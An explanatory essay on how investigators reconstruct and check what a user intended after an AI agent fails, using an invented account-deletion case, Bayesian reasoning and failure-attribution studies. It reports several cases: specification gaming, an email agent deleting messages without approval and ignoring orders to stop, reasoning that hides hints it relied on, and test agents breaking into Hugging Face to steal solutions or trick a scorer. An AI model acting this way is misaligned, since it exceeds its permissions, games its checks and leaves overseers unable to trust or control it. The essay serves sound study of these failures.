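# Reconstructing the intended goal after an AI system's reasoning fails, and checking the reconstruction

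## The goals that can come apart when an AI system fails

When an AI system does something its user did not want, someone usually has to find out why, for example by identifying which step went wrong or which tool returned bad data. The investigator also needs to know what the system should have been doing, and quite often nobody wrote that down. The investigator then has only a record of the run and whatever the user provided at the start, such as an instruction, a scoring formula or a set of tests. Goal reconstruction means inferring from this material what the user wanted, and then checking the inference.

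The right repair depends on which goals diverged. If the request left out something the user cared about, better wording might prevent the next failure. If the request was fine but the system pursued a different goal, better wording will probably do little, and the fault lies in the system's training or design. The system may also have done exactly what the user wanted at the time, and the user now regrets it. In that case, it is unclear whether anything malfunctioned.

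### An invented case

In an invented example, a manager at a firm with an online service tells an AI agent (a language model with access to tools, here the firm's customer database) to "delete inactive accounts". The instruction comes with a test that passes when no remaining account has a last login more than 365 days ago. The agent deletes 1,000 accounts and the test passes, but 80 of those accounts still had paid subscriptions. Customers complain, and the manager objects. The sample data she looked at when she wrote the request included no inactive accounts with paid subscriptions. The record of the run shows that the agent noticed the subscription column but set it aside because the request did not mention it.

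What did she want? There are at least three candidate goals:

- **A:** delete every account that has been dormant for 365 days.
- **B:** do the same, but keep the accounts that are paying.
- **C:** delete only the accounts that their holders have closed.

If A is right, all 1,000 deletions were correct and the manager has changed her mind. If B is right, 920 were correct and 80 were mistakes. If C is right, the failure is worse, because dormancy was the wrong thing to test for and the facts don't show how many of the 1,000 accounts had been closed by their holders.

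### Two places to lose a goal

The *intended goal* is what the person who set the task wanted when they set it. The *specification* is what the system received to express that goal, which in the manager's case is three words and a test. The *pursued goal* is what the system's behaviour was directed at. The *outcome* is the state of affairs the run produced, whether or not anyone wanted it.

The outcome is separate from the system's report of it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's closing message is part of the *trace* (also called the transcript or trajectory), which is the record of the run's inputs, written reasoning, actions, tool results and final output. In the deletion case, the trace would include the manager's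 request, each database query and its result, and the passage about the subscription column.

A specification can also be a *reward function*, as is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. The reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent gets into, and training adjusts the agent to maximise the total. A designer might award one point for each dormant account that disappears. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) notes that the standard mathematics defines the best behaviour for a given reward function but doesn't cover where the function came from. The function also doesn't include the designer's reason for choosing those numbers.

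Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification describes everything the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is the proxy that the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. This formula doesn't account for whether the mug breaks. The revealed specification is the robot's observed behaviour.

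A goal can be lost in either of the two gaps between the three levels. The first gap is between the person and the specification. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace many such losses to implicit assumptions about details that did not occur to the designer. For example, the manager had no reason to think about dormant customers who were still paying, because her sample data included none.

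The second gap lies between the specification and the agent. If the agent had read the wrong column and deleted every account *created* over 365 days ago, including those of people who logged in yesterday, the manager's wording would not have been to blame. The test would still have passed, because an account with a last login over a year ago must also be over a year old. This gap can also arise in training, when an agent learns a goal that fits the reward there but differs from it in other situations (goal misgeneralization). *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses "intent gap" for the whole distance between what a user means and what a program does. Users care about that whole distance, but an investigator has to measure the two gaps separately to learn which one to fix.

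If B is right, the loss in the invented case seems to have happened at the first gap, because the agent did what the words and the test called for, and neither contained an exception for paying accounts. It could also be argued that the agent misread the instruction. A request to a competent assistant normally relies on some common sense, and the agent could see the subscription column, so the instruction, properly understood, already protected paying customers. The test result would be the same either way, so it cannot settle which explanation is correct.

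*Specification gaming* is the usual term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designer wanted. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent instead flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

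Under the definition just given, deleting the 80 accounts counts as specification gaming if the manager wanted B, but not if she wanted A. An investigator must therefore know the intended goal before applying the label, so the label cannot help them find it. Rudner and Toner use the term more narrowly, only for techniques with no connection to what the operator wanted, which would exclude deleting dormant accounts.

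A system can also fail a test while serving the user well. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy during a simulated flight-booking benchmark. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's judgement, served the user better than the expected answer would have. An airline with that policy might disagree, so the reconstruction depends on whose goal is meant. In the deletion case it is the manager's, not the customers' or the firm's.

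### What she wanted, would have said, or wants now

"What did the manager want?" can mean three things: what she wanted when she wrote the request, what she would have said then if someone had asked about dormant accounts that were still paying, or what she wants now that she has seen the complaints. Someone reconstructing her goal can try to answer any of these questions, but a lot of confusion comes from starting with one and ending with another.

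The default target is what she wanted when she wrote the request. A wish she formed after the complaints cannot have been lost in either gap, because she did not have it when she wrote the request. It would also be odd to fault the agent for failing to serve that wish.

This target can include wishes the manager wasn't thinking about at the time, so her intended goal need not have been A just because paying accounts never crossed her mind. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a similar example in *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone says "Shew the children a game", the other person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and ruled them out when he gave the order. Surely he need not have, and his protest can still be truthful. The manager, too, may have had a settled wish never to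 cut off a paying customer, which would be part of what she wanted even if she gave it no thought that day. An investigator needs evidence that she had this wish, such as how she treated paying customers before. Her protest alone is weak evidence, since she would probably also protest if her goal had been A.

What the manager *would have said* is a separate question, and the idea of asking it comes from law. Aristotle observes in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general and that some cases do not fit them. In such cases, he thinks it right to correct the omission by supplying "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". The same approach seems attractive for the 80 accounts. We would imagine the manager back at her desk, tell her about them, and write down her answer.

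There may be no answer to write down. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that people who make rules have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim" (quoted in Shiner, 2011, *Hart on Judicial Discretion*). In the thought experiment, the manager learns that dormant paying accounts exist, which removes her ignorance but does not make her aim any more determinate. If she had never weighed a tidy database against subscription income, her aim did not cover the case, and learning about it would prompt her to make a new decision. That decision might well depend on whether she was asked "shall I cancel 80 paying customers?" or "shall I keep 80 accounts that nobody has opened for a year?"

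Wittgenstein makes the same point about concepts. If someone else drew a sharp boundary around the word "game", he says, he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, "For I did not want to draw one at all." Asking the person may not help either. He describes someone who gives a definition when asked but is ready to withdraw it at the next difficulty, and he doubts that it still makes sense to speak of *the* rule this person follows. Lahiri writes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. That seems right for cases the user has settled, but in other cases the user may not have formed any intent.

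More careful wording would have avoided only part of this. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart argues that general language has much less of an advantage over examples, as a way of telling people what to do, than lawyers once supposed. In a sense, the manager had both general language ("inactive accounts") and examples (the sample of rows in front of her), but neither covered the paying customers.

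It is also hard to decide how much to tell the imaginary manager. If she learns only that some dormant accounts are paying, she may not care. If she also learns that there are 80 of them, that they will all complain, and that she will spend a week apologizing, she will certainly say to keep them. But by then she knows nearly everything the real manager knows today, so the exercise amounts to asking what she wants now.

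The question is still useful. Many unforeseen cases are easy because everything else the person wanted supports the same answer, and paying customers may well be one of these. An account with three dollars of unspent credit is harder. The person may also have been content to leave a borderline case to the agent. Shiner discusses Ronald Dworkin's example of a lieutenant who orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, and another who tells him to pick any five. The first order requires judgement but sets a standard the sergeant has to meet. The second leaves the choice to him, so it would be a mistake to look for the five men the lieutenant "really" meant. An investigator who finds that a goal was left open in this way should report that.

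The manager's current goal is the easiest of the three to establish, because we can ask her. It is also the right goal to ask about before the next run. Using her answer as evidence of what she wanted earlier needs care, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember their earlier aims as clearer than they were (a form of hindsight bias).

### Weighing the candidates

Evidence about goals rarely proves anything outright, so it makes more sense to give each candidate goal a probability and update the probabilities as evidence comes in. To do this with Bayes' rule, we multiply each candidate's previous probability by how probable the new evidence would be if that candidate were the true goal, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

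In an example from Lahiri, a user asks a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean "keep one copy of each number", which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or "drop every number that occurs more than once", which gives 1, 3, 4. Suppose an investigator starts with a probability of 75% for the first meaning and 25% for the second (all the percentages here are made up). The investigator then finds a comment in which the user calls the result "the one-offs", and guesses that 5% of people who meant the first would write that, compared with 30% of people who meant the second. Multiplying gives 75 × 0.05 = 3.75 and 25 × 0.30 = 7.5. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities are now 33% for keeping one copy and 67% for dropping the repeated numbers.

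The comment did this because it was six times as probable on one reading as on the other. That factor is the *likelihood ratio*. When it equals one, the evidence changes nothing, however vivid it is. The manager's sample data has this weakness. Since the sample held no dormant paying account, A and B call for the same deletions on it, and a manager who wanted A and a manager who wanted B could each have looked at those rows and written the same three words. The request therefore does little to separate the two. (Inferring what a designer wanted from the reward function she wrote, and from the situations she had in mind when she wrote it, goes by the name of inverse reward design.)

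Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals on the list. The manager may have wanted the dormant accounts removed after each holder got a warning email. If nobody has thought of that goal, its probability will stay at zero whatever the evidence, and the probabilities of A, B and C will still add up to 100%. The inputs are also judgements. Someone who thought "the one-offs" was equally natural on both readings would have stayed at 75%, and could not have found the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

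In the manager's case, a planning note from before the run may contain a *recorded goal*, a statement of the intended goal that somebody made in advance and kept. If it does, the investigator can check the reconstruction against it. The investigator doesn't open the note until the reconstruction is finished, because anyone who read it first would almost certainly write a reconstruction that agreed with it.

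## Deciding whether the goal or the execution failed

Reconstructing a goal takes time, and many failures don't need it. If the database had gone down halfway through the manager's deletion job, nobody would have to ask what she meant by "inactive". The first step is therefore to work out roughly where the run went wrong and whether the goal was involved.

### Six questions

The questions below follow the goal from the person who sets the task, through the system, to the test that scores the result.

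1. Did the specification ask for the wrong thing, or leave something out? To find out, compare the instruction, reward or tests with other signs of what the person wanted, such as earlier requests or the way they handled similar cases.
2. Was the specification right, but the system took up a different goal? The first plan it wrote is useful here, and so are its early actions, which may already fit the other goal.
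3. Did the system start with the right goal and lose it partway? Look for a point where its actions change direction, and check whether the model still had the instruction in front of it at that point.
4. Did the system keep the goal but plan or act badly? Typical signs are a skipped step, a malformed database query or a misread result.
5. Was the task impossible? Compare the request with the tools and access that the system had.
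6. Was the run right and the test wrong? Try the test on a result that the person accepts, and see whether it fails.

In the deletion case, some of these questions are easy to answer. The tools worked, the agent deleted the accounts it set out to delete, and nothing suggests that it lost a three-word instruction. The agent's work passed the test, so the test didn't reject good work, though it may have wrongly accepted bad work. That leaves the first two questions. The agent's written reasoning is relevant to both, but it may not be a reliable account of why the agent acted, since models' written reasoning isn't always reliable in this way.

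### An instruction lost during a run

Even when the user's instruction is known, it can be hard to show that the system lost it partway. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to tidy her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old messages from some accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without asking her. It kept going when she told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

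In replies included in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue said the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run fills that space, the software replaces older text with a shorter summary. Yue said her instruction was lost in this process.

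If Yue is right, this is a clear case of the third question. The agent gave a different account. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That would mean the agent still had the instruction when it acted against it. But Yue had just repeated the instruction in her question, so an agent that had lost it would probably have been about as likely to give the same answer.

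Compaction doesn't obviously explain the whole incident either. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes a screenshot in which the agent announces that it will trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on a keep list. Yue told it not to, but it kept deleting. Losing an old instruction would not by itself make an agent ignore a new one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files. She thought she might have missed one, but said she hadn't figured that part out yet. If she did miss one, part of the fault lies in the specification, which would have included instructions both to act independently and to wait.

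The most useful evidence would be the summary that replaced the older messages. If it omits the request to wait, that supports Yue's explanation. If it includes the request, the cause must be something else. The right repair also depends on whether the summary kept the request. After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a memory file, which Tom's Hardware notes survives compaction. That should help an agent that forgets the rule, but probably not one that has the rule and ignores it.

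### A different goal learned in training

A system can also have the wrong goal from the start without misreading anything. In goal misgeneralization, a system trained with a correct reward still ends up with a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this as behaviour in a new situation that fits some other goal but not the intended one, by a system that still has the abilities the intended goal requires. An ability counts as present if a little tuning or better prompting would bring it out. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

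The main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent has to discover the correct order in which to visit the spheres, which changes every time. It gains reward for reaching the correct next sphere and loses reward for reaching a wrong one. During training, a second player, the "expert", often visits the spheres in the correct order and may disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order once the expert had gone.

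The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the reward it was getting. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, but it still steered around the obstacles skilfully, so its ability to navigate was intact.

The reward was correct, since it always depended on the order of the spheres and never on following anyone. But with an expert around, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other player" required the same path. A high score in training was equally likely under either goal, so it could not show which one the agent had learned. The anti-expert separated the two goals because they required different paths when it was present.

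Shah and colleagues contrast this with a plain loss of ability. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent also failed to cope with a new situation in this case, but its behavior didn't suggest that it was pursuing a different goal.

The anti-expert run is evidence about the goal the agent pursued. The researchers already knew the intended goal because they had designed the task. An investigator who had only a recording of the run and assumed the agent was doing what its designers wanted would conclude that they had wanted a follower.

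Language models can do something similar. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the model had to ask for the values of two unknowns. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt contained an instruction to give the value once the model knew all the variables, but every example had included a question to the user.

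With real products it can be much harder to tell whether the feedback was right. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that most of its training questions were innocent. If so, the goal of giving informative answers would have fitted the training as well as the intended goal did. But raters were instructed to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the specification was at fault, and the model learned what it was trained to do. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the matter open. The transcript can't settle it, so one would have to look at the ratings.

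### How well people and models sort failures

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how often the goal is the problem. It collected 170 failed runs by AI agents (115 in an earlier abstract). Annotators first marked every point at which an agent was not making progress toward a correct outcome. They then chose the *critical failure step*, the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover, and gave it one of nine categories.

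Three of these categories concern the goal. The agent may misread what the user wants. The request may be under-specified, so that the agent lacks information it needs, such as an address or a date, and either goes ahead without it or fails to ask. Or the user may want something that no available tool can do. The table gives the share of failed runs in each of these categories. The last column gives the share of runs in which Barke and colleagues' automated method found the exact critical step, using its standard judging procedure and its best inputs.

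| Type of task | Failed runs | Goal misread | Under-specified | No suitable tool | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 15.4% | 33.3% | 5.1% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 0% | 19% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 9.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 36.4% |
| Runs from two older benchmarks | 45 | 6.7% | 0% | 2.2% | 61.5% |

These percentages add up to about 40 of the 170 runs, or a little under a quarter. In customer service, the share was more than half. The rest were mostly execution failures, such as misinterpreting a tool's output or departing from a correct plan.

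I would not expect these shares to carry over to jobs like the manager's.

Most of the tasks came from benchmarks with a known right answer, and none of the nine categories covers a faulty test or a specification that clearly asks for the wrong thing. If the manager wanted to keep paying accounts (goal B), the nearest label for her request is "under-specified", but it fits poorly because the agent finished the job without running into a gap that stopped it.

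Barke and colleagues' automated method derives rules from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far, then checks each step against them. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and the method generated a rule to recount them in the tool's response. A language model acting as judge reads the trace and the list of broken rules, then names the critical step and its category. The high score on cloud incidents looks less impressive because those runs had a median length of three steps and the judge scored about 80% without the list.

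Results for the goal categories were uneven. In customer service, the list of broken rules raised the judge's accuracy on misread goals from 6% to 61%. Under-specified requests were the most common category there, and the judge got none of them right with or without the list, probably because missing information doesn't break any rule. The method can catch an agent that contradicts its instructions, but it has little to check on points the instructions don't cover, such as the 80 paying accounts.

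The human annotators agreed with each other much better, with an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs that three people labelled independently (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But they used the same definitions, and different definitions can give different answers. An older benchmark, Who&When, labels step 3 of one run as the failure, because a web-browsing agent could not open some documents. Barke and colleagues point out that the system recovered by giving the job to an agent that reads files. They put the critical failure at step 33, where that second agent tried to read a file that did not exist.

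*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is a single right answer about what made a run fail. The Who&When dataset labels one faulty step in each of its 184 runs. For the 2026 paper, three experts separately reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how to do the task. One analyst might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept their starting with code.

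This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Barke and colleagues' annotators shared definitions and looked for one critical step, whereas In and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on what a correct run should look like. The experts also had the task description, so they were mostly disagreeing about method, not about what the user wanted. An investigator can accept several suspect steps if they all point to the same answer among the six questions. If one suspect step suggests a misread goal and another a bad database query, the investigator should keep both explanations open.

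In and colleagues also think that single-answer scoring has made language models look worse at this than they are. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On hand-built agent systems, where a perfect match would score 1, the best model scored 0.44, which is well above the 0.13 for a random ranking but still far from reliable.

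### When the labels or the scoring are wrong

High scores can also mislead. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (October 2026) tested whether a program could score well on three newer benchmarks, Who&When Pro, AFTraj and Aegis, without comparing different steps of a run. Finding a mistaken step usually requires that comparison. On all three benchmarks, simple predictors matched or beat the language model GPT-4.1.

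The clearest case was a set of 311 text-game runs in Who&When Pro, which made each run fail by inserting an error at one step. A simple word-based classifier that read one step at a time found the faulty step in every run, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. An even easier method, choosing the last step with any written reasoning, was right 99.7% of the time because the insertion process had left no reasoning after the error.

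Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models, which then scored almost perfectly. But when they added plausible reasoning after the faulty step and left the error where it was, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, compared with at most 9 for models without that training. A company that picks its failure-analysis tool by benchmark score could easily choose one that identifies the wrong step in real runs.

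AFTraj mixes inserted errors with natural failures, which agents made on their own. A classifier that saw only the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3%. It beat GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors, 65.7% to 48.1%, but did far worse on the natural failures, 20.0% to 54.5%. The natural failures are closer to what an investigator faces. Xu and Gao did not audit AgentRx or the original Who&When, so their results don't show that those labels have the same problem.

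Aegis provides a real example of the sixth question, where the answer is right and the test is wrong. Its task is to name the agents at fault in a conversation. Xu and Gao found 417 places where a name in the answer key matched no speaker in the conversation, and 275 of these differed only in capitalization or stray spaces. A judge could therefore name the right agent and be marked wrong. After they fixed the formatting, GPT-4.1's score on a partial-credit measure rose from 50.0% to 67.3%, so some of the errors first counted against the model came from the answer key.

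Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, include the grader among the possible causes of a failure, along with the model, the software around it and the environment it works in. They also found that language models tend to settle on a plausible cause too early when the record is long. They tested this on 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Asking Claude Opus 4.8 to reconsider its answer raised its score only from 0.471 to 0.479, while asking it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read raised the score to 0.608. With GPT-5.5, both requests worked equally well. On short records, the extra rounds often led the model to abandon a correct answer, so asking it to keep looking is useful mainly when part of the record is still unread.

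### Calling a run a failure already assumes a goal

All of this work starts with runs that somebody has already judged to be failures, and that judgment requires some idea of the goal. Barke and colleagues mark a failure where the agent is not progressing toward a *correct* outcome. Raj and colleagues look for the first departure from a *correct* execution. A judge using the AgentRx checklist must be able to state the user's goal before concluding that an agent merely strayed from its plan. This is usually fine in a benchmark, where the task comes with a right answer, but in the manager's case the investigator is still trying to find the right answer.

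The passage where the agent sets aside the subscription column reads the same whichever goal the manager had. If she wanted every dormant account gone (goal A), the agent reasoned well, because the column was irrelevant. If she wanted to keep the paying accounts (goal B), the agent reasoned badly, and this passage is a good candidate for the critical failure step.

So an investigator who calls that passage a reasoning error has already assumed that she wanted B, or something like it. Citing the error as evidence of that goal would be circular. This mistake is tempting for an investigator who has seen the complaints, because people tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly.

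The way to avoid the circle is to keep the classification provisional, with a separate answer for each candidate goal:

| If the manager wanted | Provisional classification |
|---|---|
| A: delete all dormant accounts | No failure in the run; she has changed her mind |
| B: delete them, but keep paying accounts | The specification left out an exception, or the agent misread a request that implied one |
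| C: delete only accounts that holders had closed | The specification was wrong, since the test measured dormancy |

The investigator can first establish the facts that are the same in every row, such as whether the queries ran properly, whether the agent read the right columns and whether it still had the instruction when it started deleting. The investigator then has to choose between the rows, using evidence that doesn't depend on having called the run a failure. The manager's past treatment of paying customers or a planning note from before the run would qualify. The investigator should settle on a classification only after checking the reconstructed goal.

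Many failures don't need this much care. If the agent had deleted accounts by creation date, active customers would have lost theirs. That would be wrong under A, B and C, so the investigator could immediately call it a failure and correct the query.

The manager can also make the next run safer before the final classification. She could require the agent to list the accounts it plans to delete and get her approval first, which would help whichever goal she had. After what happened to Yue's inbox, she should put that rule where compaction can't remove it, and preferably have the database enforce it.

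## Using the agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning (their *chain of thought*) before they act. In the deletion case, the agent's remark about setting aside the subscription column is good evidence of the goal it pursued but almost no evidence of what the manager wanted.

### What the remark about subscriptions can show

Suppose we guess that an agent trying to delete every dormant account (goal A) would write a remark like this in 30% of runs, and that an agent trying to spare paying customers (goal B) would write it in only 1%, since it would have had a reason to use the column. The likelihood ratio is then 30 to 1 in favour of A as the pursued goal. The remark also shows that the agent saw the column, so making it easier to find probably wouldn't prevent the next failure.

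The manager's request does little to distinguish A from B, and the agent's reasoning can't contain more information about her wishes than the agent received. The agent's remark is therefore about equally likely whether she wanted A or B, which means its likelihood ratio is about one.

Sometimes the agent has received information that the investigator hasn't seen. For example, the agent might refer in its reasoning to an email in which the manager promised never to cut off a paying customer. That would be a valuable lead, but the investigator should find and read the email, because the agent may have misunderstood it.

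### Following the task through the trace

Written reasoning can also show how the agent restated the task, which constraints it noticed or dropped, and when its understanding changed. An investigator can look for this in four steps:

1. Copy out, in order, every passage where the agent states what it is trying to do. Include plans, to-do lists, notes in memory files and any summary that replaced older text. Keep the exact words, because a paraphrase can easily add or remove the detail in dispute.
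2. Compare each passage with the original instruction, and note anything the agent added, dropped or made more specific.
3. Mark the first difference that matters under at least one candidate goal. Then look at what the agent read just before it, such as a tool result, a message or a summary.
4. Check whether the agent's later actions fit the aim it had stated. If it wrote that it would delete closed accounts but then selected accounts by login date, the statement is poor evidence of the goal it pursued.

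In the deletion case, the first difference might be that the agent rewrote "inactive accounts" as "accounts with no login for 365 days", taking the number from the test. This change would be harmless if the manager wanted A or B, but if she wanted to delete only accounts that their holders had closed (goal C), it would be where the agent committed to the wrong task.

The remark about subscriptions would not count as a difference, because the instruction contained no exception for the agent to drop. The procedure compares the agent's words with the manager's words, so it can't detect a wish she never expressed. If she wanted B, the investigator might read the whole trace and find that the agent had followed the instruction.

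### How often models mention what influenced them

The procedure only works if the agent writes down what influenced it. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question and adding a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

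Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates are approximate because it isn't always clear what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

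These experiments used exam questions, not failed jobs, and they measured whether a model mentions an influence, which is not the same as recovering a goal. But they do give a rough idea of how much an investigator can infer from silence. Imagine that the agent's reasoning had never mentioned subscriptions, and the investigator wanted to know whether the column had affected its choices anyway. If the agent resembled Young's most forthcoming model, silence would be about ten times as probable if the column had played no part. If it resembled the least forthcoming one, silence would be only about 1.7 times as probable, which is hardly worth anything. (This assumes that an agent that ignored the column would never mention it.)

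An omission from a system's reasoning may be even weaker evidence when the system has learned to exploit its reward. Young reports that Chen and colleagues also found that when training made a model rely on hints to earn reward, its reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Investigators of specification gaming should therefore be especially careful not to conclude that a system wasn't exploiting a loophole just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

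Counting mentions can also mislead in the other direction. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer at the end, even if the hint had no effect on its reasoning. The paper, which tested three fairly small models, also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that omits one influence may still be accurate about the others. In the deletion case, the agent's stated reason for ignoring the column could be true but incomplete, and the test, for instance, may also have mattered.

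A remark that precedes an action in the trace may have been written after the model had already decided on that action. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that examined models' internal activity and found that some models settle on an answer early, then keep writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

Rerunning the model can help show whether a passage in its reasoning influenced the outcome. *Thought Branches* (2025) does this for hints by restarting a model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers that follow. An investigator could restart the deletion agent many times from just before the remark, using a copy of the database. If it deleted paying accounts equally often whether or not it wrote anything about subscriptions, the remark probably had little influence. This requires access to the same model, which investigators don't always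 have.

### Explanations given after the failure

Asking an agent after a run why it did something usually yields weaker evidence than anything it wrote during the run. When a model writes reasoning and then issues a command, the reasoning is part of the text from which it produces the command, so the reasoning could have influenced what it did. When asked later, the model rereads whatever remains of the trace and comes up with an account that fits, much as an outsider would, and that account could not have influenced the command.

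The agent also has more information by then. The question may reveal that something went wrong, or even contain the answer, as Summer Yue's question to her email agent did. If the manager asks "why did you delete my paying customers?", the agent may well apologize for breaking a rule that she never gave it.

Even during a run, a model's messages to users may be less complete than its reasoning. Using a keyword count, Young found signs that a model had recognized the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of final answers. Those answers were not explanations requested after a failure, and the gap for such explanations could be larger or smaller. Still, the result is a reason to read the reasoning before the agent's closing message.

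An explanation can still be useful as a lead. If the agent claims it found a rule in a configuration file, the investigator can open the file.

### What developers report about current models

Most of the models in these experiments are now some way behind the best available. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published about how well an observer can follow and check their models' reasoning. All three have reported that doing so is becoming harder.

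OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and reported that Astra can complete far more tasks without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but called its reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class.

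The change at OpenAI matters even for simple jobs. Deleting rows from a database takes little thought, so a model like Astra might do it without writing anything about subscriptions. An investigator who found no restatement of the task couldn't tell whether the agent had understood it, misunderstood it or never considered the difficult cases.

All of this is hard to quantify. Davies and Bearman found that no developer publishes all five of the measures they recommend, which include how readable the reasoning is and how well it reflects what the model computed. The published results come mostly from developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. Developers also have reasons to withhold the full reasoning, such as preventing competitors from training models on it, so the manager's firm might never see the text its investigator needs.

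With current models, a clear statement of what the agent was trying to do still seems worth taking seriously, especially if its later actions fit that goal. The absence of such a statement is much less informative.

### Working out a motive from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' instructions allowed them to attack only a designated target, and only through one specified weakness, so OpenAI clearly had not wanted them to attack Hugging Face. It was unclear what the agents were trying to achieve.

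OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation of the models' aim on 21 July, saying that they had broken in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* also described the aim as stealing solutions.

Five weeks later, three outside researchers gave a different answer in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

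The two accounts overlap, since stealing a solution and tricking the scorer are both ways to get a passing grade. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, called the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", which fits either account. But the fix depends on which account is right. Protecting the solutions better would remove much of the incentive for agents trying to get solutions, but not for agents trying to learn how the scorer works.

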